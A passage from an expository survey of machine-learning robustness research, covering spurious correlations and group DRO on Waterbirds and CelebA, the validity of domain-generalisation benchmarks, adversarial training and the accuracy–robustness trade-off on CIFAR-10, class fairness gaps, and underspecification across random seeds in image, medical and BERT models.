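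Sanyal and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier puts weight on k irrelevant features, with sizes between τ and M. The new source shifts these features against the weights by γ on average, and the shift of each feature varies independently with standard deviation σ. If C is the highest score that any case receives on the classifier's positive side, then the shift moves a case from that side to the other with probability at least

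1 − exp[−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)],

provided that kτγ is greater than C. Take weights of 0.1, an average shift of 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a highest score of 1. With 50 irrelevant features, the shift lowers scores by 1.25 on average, and the theorem says that at least half of the positive predictions will flip. With 100 features the average fall is 2.5, and practically all of them will.

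When some training labels are wrong, more training data can raise a classifier's accuracy on familiar data but lower it on shifted data. This happened in a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of the labels flipped. Larger training sets contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them. Without label errors, more data improved accuracy on both kinds of data.

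The simulation is less worrying than it looks because Sanyal and colleagues defined each shift using the signs of the trained classifier's own weights. Every classifier therefore faced a shift aimed against it, a case that Miller and colleagues' derivation excludes. When the shift was at right angles to the weights, the correlation was positive again.

Their experiments with images are more convincing, because the new test data did not depend on the model. In one, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit, shown in one of two colours, was less than 5. Colour was a misleading clue because it matched the label for 35% of the digits in one training set and 70% in another, but for only 10% of the test digits. The researchers trained networks of different widths until they fitted every training label. Accuracy on familiar and new data rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many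 were wrong, the networks that did better on familiar data did worse on new data.

The other experiment used about 400 networks and satellite images with five labels. In 90% of the training images, the type of object matched the region of the world in a fixed way, and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The results depended on the combination of conditions:

| Wrong labels | Label linked to region | Network fits every training label | Correlation between accuracies |
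|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Yes | No | Yes | Almost zero |

So neither a misleading clue nor wrong labels were enough to reverse the line. A corruption rate of one half is also far higher than most developers would accept. The third row suggests a fairly easy precaution, which is to stop training before the network memorises the errors.

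### Waterbirds and the worst group

The link between region and label in the satellite experiment is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on most training examples but does not always hold. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study how such patterns affect accuracy (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

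A network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images with the same mix as the training images, but only 60.0% on its worst group. That group made up just 1.2% of the images, so its 40% error rate added less than half a percentage point to the overall error rate. There was a similar gap on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. A network that predicted hair colour was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

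Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes the training objective. Instead of the average loss over all examples, the developer minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

This also protects against changes in the mix of groups, because the loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the highest one. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, which sets how much that group's examples count, and raises the weights of groups with high loss.

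At first, changing the objective left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%. The network had already memorised nearly every training image, including those in the small groups, so the highest group loss on the training set was close to zero and there was almost nothing left to reduce. Its errors appeared mainly on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented complete memorisation, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst CelebA group.

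Models with nearly equal average accuracy can differ widely in worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, early stopping with the ordinary objective gave an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Group DRO gave a similar average, 93.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, about 79 points higher. Among the Waterbirds networks trained with the ordinary objective, though, worst-group accuracy rose with average accuracy. Averages of 93.8%, 95.7% and 97.3% came with worst-group accuracies of 6.7%, 21.3% and 60.0%.

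Equal sampling means showing the network each group equally often. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading clue that the sentences contradict each other.

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
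| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points and raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points. The method requires the developer to know the misleading clue in advance and to label every training example with its group.

Later methods need fewer labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that JTT, which uses group labels only in the validation data to choose settings, reaches 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses no group labels. A trained network classifies typical images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions individually, so a fixed change to the input flips its answers on the exceptions far more often. Giving these exceptions more weight in a new round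 of training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

Very small groups also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that validation accuracy consistently overestimated the final accuracy of corrected models and, on one version of CelebA, led to the wrong setting being chosen. If a validation set contains only two examples of a group, a developer who tries enough settings will find one that gets both right by luck.

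### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and specialised training methods show less benefit on other benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each combine several sources. When they tuned every method carefully, ordinary training did as well as the methods designed for new sources. This result and accuracy on the line could mean that spurious correlations seldom do much harm in practice, or that the benchmarks leave out the shifts that would expose the harm.

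Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. For example, one classifier might use an animal's shape to distinguish cows from camels and be right 75% of the time everywhere. Another might use only the background and be right 90% of the time on the training source, where most cows stand on grass. If the background still matches the animal in 80% of the new photographs, the second classifier is more accurate on both sources and accuracy on the line holds, even though this classifier ignores the animal. It becomes less accurate than the first only if the match falls below 75%. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance on spurious correlations, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined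 still show the line, so the researchers consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A test set in which most patients already have tubes would not reveal this problem.

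The argument is sound as advice about testing a remedy, since a benchmark that lacks the problem cannot show whether the remedy works. It does not show how common the problem is. Keeping only the datasets without the line selects the hard cases, and a developer whose new data resemble ImageNet-V2 can still reasonably rely on the line. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that on Camelyon17, one of these hard cases, ordinary training of a pretrained network gave an average accuracy of 88.7% and a specialised method gave 96.7%.

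Even benchmarks designed around spurious correlations can rank methods very differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose three tests of a benchmark: ordinary training should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the results should agree with those from benchmarks where the misleading clue causes a similar amount of difficulty. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three, while Waterbirds and CelebA did comparatively well. Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure how much difficulty the clue causes in their own data and trust the most similar benchmark, instead of averaging over all of them.

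### Reversed trends inside pooled data

A benchmark that shows the line overall may still contain many images where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such images in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new images each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy on familiar data. The table gives the largest subsets they report with a correlation below −0.3.

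| New test data | Size | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
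| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the x-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset. A search through so many subsets could find a reversed correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models not used in the search. The reversal was weaker, but still present, when these models also had different designs. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the reversed subsets are not just collections of difficult or mislabelled images.

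The share of reversed images can exaggerate the harm, because a correlation does not show how much accuracy is lost. If a better model gains 10 percentage points on 23% of the x-rays and loses one point on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points, and most patients are only slightly worse off. It is also hard to say what the reversed images have in common. In the wildlife data, many show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the excluded images look more like the training photographs. Among the x-rays, one category of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to identify the patients at risk.

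### Large pretrained models

A pretrained model first learns from a large general dataset, and a developer may then fine-tune it, or train it further, on images for a particular task. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet had higher accuracy on both familiar and new data than networks trained from scratch. When the pretrained networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images, their two accuracies fell on the same line as those of networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs they fell on a different line, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from many more angles than the training cameras did.

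CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, can classify pictures without fine-tuning, and when used this way on CIFAR-10 it was slightly above the line. CLIP and its successors also do very well on older benchmarks meant to test models on new sources, but this may be due more to their training data than to an ability to handle unfamiliar images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP models on only natural photographs or only renditions, such as drawings. These models did about as badly as models trained on ImageNet on the kind of image missing from their training data. So sketches are probably not a new source for an ordinary CLIP model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds the standard benchmarks too easy for models of this scale, and suggests that their images may have been in the pretraining data.

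Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that combine vision and language on the reversed subsets, again without fine-tuning. The trend was positive, with correlations from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for Camelyon17. They warn against reading this as robustness, because either both sets of images were new to the models, so the comparison no longer involves a familiar source, or both were already in the models' training data.

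Accuracy on the line therefore seems to hold in large pretrained models, although familiar and new data are much harder to tell apart for them. Pretrained models can also have low worst-group accuracy, as did the standard pretrained networks that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA. The reversal caused by label errors happens only if a model memorises them, which is less likely in pretraining on a huge collection than in fine-tuning on a small, noisy one. Most of this evidence comes from models several generations older than the ones companies now sell. Newer tests, such as the one in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), look for spurious correlations directly in large vision-language models. That paper used only GPT-4o in the early steps of choosing questions, so its test may miss spurious correlations that affect other models.

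## Image classifiers under adversarial changes

An image classifier can be accurate on familiar images and still fail on images that an attacker has slightly altered to fool it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that correctly labelled 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, usually too little for a person to notice, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

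Standard accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker makes the most harmful change to each image that a set limit allows.

### How small changes add up

A classifier that adds up many weak clues shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 10,000 features, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean for each class is now three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

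Now an attacker moves every feature by 0.06 towards the other class. Each change is small compared with the noise, but they all point the same way, so the average also moves by 0.06. This puts it three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. Random changes of the same size would do almost no harm, because they would cancel out as the noise does.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet models and found that smaller changes could fool the ones with higher standard accuracy. According to its fitted curve, fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the change needed to fool one with 60% accuracy.

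### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the training objective. Instead of the average loss on the training images, the developer minimises the average of

max over allowed changes δ of L(x + δ, y),

where L is the usual loss for an image x with label y. Group DRO uses a maximum over groups in a similar way. Since nobody can try every allowed change, an algorithm searches for a bad one. It starts with a random change and repeatedly moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, without exceeding the limit. With ten such steps, a round of training costs nine times as much as usual, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

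Tsipras and colleagues trained the same network design both ways on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change, out of 255 | Ordinary training: standard / robust accuracy | Adversarial training: standard / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% / 1.0% | 89.6% / 69.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% / 0.1% | 86.5% / 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% / 0.0% | 79.6% / 41.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved robustness but reduced standard accuracy, and the reduction was greater when the attacker was allowed to make larger changes. Mixing in an equal number of unaltered images gave an intermediate result, with 84.7% standard and 37.6% robust accuracy at the largest allowed change. On handwritten digits, however, adversarial training against small changes left standard accuracy about the same, and raised it when there were few training images.

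### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable for some tasks. Their example combines one reliable feature with many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature equals ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number such as the 0.03 above.

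The attacker may change every feature by 2η. That is far too little to turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1, but it turns ηy into −ηy, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered cases where the reliable feature is right, and B its error rate on those where it is wrong. Then

standard error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Suppose the reliable feature is right and the attacker reverses the weak ones. The altered case now looks just like an unaltered case with the opposite label and a wrong reliable feature. To get the altered case right, the classifier must give the answer that would be an error on the unaltered one, which it does with probability B. Similarly, when the reliable feature is wrong, the classifier is right under attack with probability A. This attacker may not be the strongest possible, so

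robust accuracy ≤ pB + (1 − p)A.

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is most robust if all its errors fall among the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong. It then misclassifies 20% of those cases and none of the others, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. In general, a classifier with standard error δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reliable feature is right. Here p is 0.95, so the limit is 19δ, or 76% for a classifier with 96% standard accuracy. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches the limit, with 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

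This derivation holds for any amount of training data. An excess risk near zero guaranteed group calibration, but here it rules out robustness, because the best possible predictor relies on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a standard linear method, trained on its ordinary loss, gets more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy on a version of this task. When trained on the adversarial loss, the same method does not use the weak features and gets 95% on both.

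They looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training used only the more strongly related ones. When they used ordinary training and added pixels from most to least useful, the later pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness.

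### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image datasets differ from this task in an important way. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found the closest pair of training images with different labels:

| Dataset | Usual limit on the attacker | Smallest distance between classes |
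|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet, photographs grouped into broad classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the attacker's limit, and distances from test images to training images of other classes are similar or larger.

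If unaltered images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can change every pixel by up to r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest unaltered image. An altered image is at most r from its original but more than r from every unaltered image of another class, so its label stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

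A gap between classes in a sample is weak evidence of a gap among all possible images of those classes. Suppose we draw 50,000 cases from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The noise alone would keep the closest pair with opposite labels more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. In CIFAR-10, the corresponding distance is about seven times the limit. The sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet no classifier with 99% standard accuracy on this task can have more than 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues accept that their conclusion about all images requires the samples to be representative.

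*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that there can be too little data to find a robust classifier even when a perfectly robust one exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence that methods and data matter. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images, so its main problem was overfitting. They then added dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. With one robust training method, dropout raised accuracy on unaltered images of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1%, and on attacked ones from 54.4% to 62.4%. The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent, and adding dropout to plain adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on attacked images.

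Tsipras and colleagues show that accuracy and robustness can conflict in ways that no training method can remove, but not how much of the conflict in classifying photographs is of this kind. Yang and colleagues show that better training can improve both at once. Their results leave open whether better training could remove the conflict completely.

### Robust accuracy in the best models

Later results suggest that much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% in the 2018 experiment, even though they tested against a stronger attack. They used a much larger network and 500 million training samples, mostly computer-generated images.

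More computing power alone will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from hundreds of training runs that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with their methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 specialised chips.

One cause of this ceiling is that some altered images no longer match their labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best model got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these to be invalid because the object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. If people could correctly label every altered image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be about 90%. This small study suggests that even people can't classify all of the benchmark's images correctly. Without the invalid images, the model's robust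 accuracy rises to 79.5%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. These are the most robust models on three of its tests:

| Dataset | Largest change, out of 255 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
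| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All three use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones, so the last column overstates how much robust training reduces accuracy. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These comparisons are still imperfect because the published figures come from different training recipes. One robust ImageNet model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

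Among robust models, standard and robust accuracy tend to rise together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average standard accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. Someone choosing among them may therefore not have to trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Adversarial training usually lowers the standard accuracy of a given design, but better data and larger networks can raise both.

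### Wider gaps between classes

Robust training can also make a classifier's accuracy less even. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared error rates for different kinds of object in CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 out of 255:

| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
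| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

On unaltered images, the gap in error rate between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Cats also gained much less protection against attack than cars did. Unlike with waterbirds on land, the cause cannot be a shortage of examples, because every class has the same number of images. But the error rates for cats and cars both roughly tripled, so the wider gap might simply reflect lower overall accuracy.

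Xu and colleagues use a theoretical example to argue that this explanation is incomplete. Two classes differ only in average and spread, and a linear classifier separates them with a threshold. For instance, a single feature might have an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the compact class, and an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the spread-out class. The threshold with the fewest errors is then −0.34. If an attacker can move the feature by 1, robust training has to separate classes whose averages are effectively −1 and 1, and the best threshold becomes 0.24.

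| Error rate | Threshold −0.34 | Threshold 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Compact class, unaltered | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Spread-out class, unaltered | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Compact class, attacked | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Spread-out class, attacked | 25.1% | 35.2% |

The robust threshold lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it does so by making more errors on the spread-out class. The average error on unaltered cases rises by only 1.6 points, while the gap between the classes more than doubles. So robust training can widen a gap without a large fall in overall accuracy. The example does not fully match CIFAR-10, where robust training raised the error on unaltered images even for the easy classes.

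Changing the objective again helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to classes with unusually high error and trained those classes against larger changes. The worst class's error rate fell from 82.7% to 69.5% under attack and from 33.8% to 26.8% on unaltered images, but the average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training widened the gaps between classes, and that adjusting class weights reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

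*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) evaluated 22 adversarially trained models, 17 of them for CIFAR-10. It calculated a robustness score for each class from how much more confident a model is in the right label than in any other. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which the researchers interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

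That interpretation is doubtful, because the scores depend on how confident a model is. The CIFAR-10 models with the largest and smallest gaps, 0.43 and 0.11, have almost the same accuracy under attack (72.9% and 73.7%). But the first model's average score is more than four times as high, which leaves more room for a large gap. Even its worst class scores higher (0.218) than the other model's best class (0.158). Inequality relative to the average score is lower in the first model, and on ImageNet it falls steadily as accuracy under attack rises. All 22 models had robust training, so there is also no ordinarily trained model to compare them with. Xu and colleagues' comparison of the same network trained both ways is better evidence that robust training widens the gaps.

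## Models with equal test accuracy that behave differently

Two models can do equally well on held-out data and still behave differently on new inputs or towards different groups of people. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many such models from the same data and network design. The loss gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so which one training returns depends on accidents such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights. When models were tested on tissue slides from a new hospital, their accuracy varied widely, partly because of such accidents.

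### More unknowns than equations

Suppose a delivery firm wants to estimate a parcel's weight from the number of red and blue boxes inside. Every parcel in its records contains one box of each colour and weighs 10 kg. If a red box weighs r and a blue box weighs b, the records give one equation with two unknowns:

r + b = 10.

A program can fit r and b by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting both to reduce the squared error, (r + b − 10)². This error depends only on the sum, so each step changes r and b by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. The starting guess therefore determines the answer:

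| Starting guess (red, blue) | Fitted weights | Parcel with one of each | Parcel with three red boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 10 kg | 15 kg |
| 8, 0 | 9, 1 | 10 kg | 27 kg |
| 0, 6 | 2, 8 | 10 kg | 6 kg |

All three models fit the records perfectly. A million more records would help the firm choose between them only if some parcels contained a different mix.

D'Amour and colleagues find the same problem in a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. At the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in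 the second. Epidemiologists use outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious, to distinguish between such cases.

### When the loss favours the wrong feature

Underspecification is different from a conflict between the loss and what people want. In one example of such a conflict, which D'Amour and colleagues mention, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model has to use the ink to reach the lowest loss. Every well-trained model would then have the same fault, and correcting it would lower accuracy on data from the training source.

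When a procedure is underspecified, some model without the fault has an equally low loss, but training may not find it. A developer can check for this by training several times and changing only the random seed, the number that sets all the random choices in a run. If the resulting models differ in how much they rely on a misleading clue, low loss does not require relying on it heavily. If they all share a fault, the cause is less clear, because a training method can consistently favour one of several equally good solutions, just as the delivery firm's program would always return 5 and 5 if it always started from zero.

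### Retraining with a different random seed

D'Amour and colleagues ran this check on several kinds of model, using stress tests, which measure behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the starting weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets, in percentage points.

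| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two ResNet-50 networks with accuracy one standard deviation below and above the average on pixelated images would classify 17.3% and 22.1% of those images correctly, though their accuracy on ordinary images would be almost the same. Accuracy varied less on ObjectNet, but pairs of ResNet-50 networks classified 51% of its images differently, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

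Neither ordinary accuracy nor accuracy on another corruption reliably predicted accuracy on a given corruption, but with only 50 or 30 runs, the experiment could have missed moderate correlations. The result is also compatible with "accuracy on the line", which appears among models whose ordinary accuracies differ by many points. Here they differ by about a tenth of a point, so even if every extra point of ordinary accuracy brought an extra point on pixelated images, this would explain almost none of the 2.4-point spread.

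The evidence from medical images is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights. They measured how well each version ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. Their scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set, which the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

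They did the same with a network that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy on two of the four skin types tested varied more across the ten versions than overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for one of these types (p = 0.29), but less easily for the other (p = 0.03). With four types tested, though, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in about 11% of such experiments. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

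### Gender associations and hospital records

BERT, an early language model, learns by filling in hidden words. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two scores measures how strongly a model associates a profession with women. The researchers correlated these differences with each profession's share of women in the United States. The other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, had a similar stress test.

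| Task | Ordinary performance | Correlation of gender associations with employment figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Ordinary performance was only weakly correlated with the strength of a model's gender associations (the rank correlations were 0.21 and 0.08), so a model can do these tasks well without strong stereotypes. The pretraining seed affected these associations as well as the fine-tuning seed. On the pronoun task, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations.

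In a direct test of stereotypes, the overall scores of the five pretrained models differed by up to 3.35 points. This is more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six models differed in size, design and training data. Rankings on a leaderboard that tests one copy of each model may therefore partly reflect differences in random seeds.

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting models' ordinary accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, but their accuracy on most of the stress tests varied much more. Two versions of a spelling-error test had a rank correlation of 0.8, but tests of different weaknesses had correlations of 0.5 or less, many of them close to zero, so a developer who has checked for one weakness still has to check for the others.

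The last experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The 15 networks, of three designs with five seeds each, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that rewards catching injuries and avoiding false alarms. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records, removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, or did both. Performance fell and the scores spread further apart, especially when they made both changes. The changes should have had little effect on a network that relied on the patient's physiology, because hospital routines largely determine when staff order tests and which ones they order together.

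Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their warnings at mostly different points in patients' records. Developers could remove the time of day as a clue, since a network trained without it did just as well on ordinary data. The test is imperfect because kidney function itself varies over the day.

Choosing the seed with the best ordinary accuracy does not solve the problem, as a study of genetic risk scores shows. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a score can use any of them interchangeably. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants but varied much more on other participants, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method of choosing variants was slightly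 better than random choice on the British participants but no better on the others.

### The same pretraining loss, different later results

Two models with very low excess risk must make similar predictions on data from the same source as the test data, because both are close to the best possible predictor. For the same reason, both must be well calibrated within large groups. The models can still differ on data from other sources, and in the internal features that a developer uses when adapting a model to a new task.

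Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the point about internal features in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained language models to fill in hidden words in artificial sentences. They generated the sentences from a random grammar, so they knew the true probability of every hidden word and could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. To test each model's internal features, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on those features to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

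| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to make later tasks harder | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

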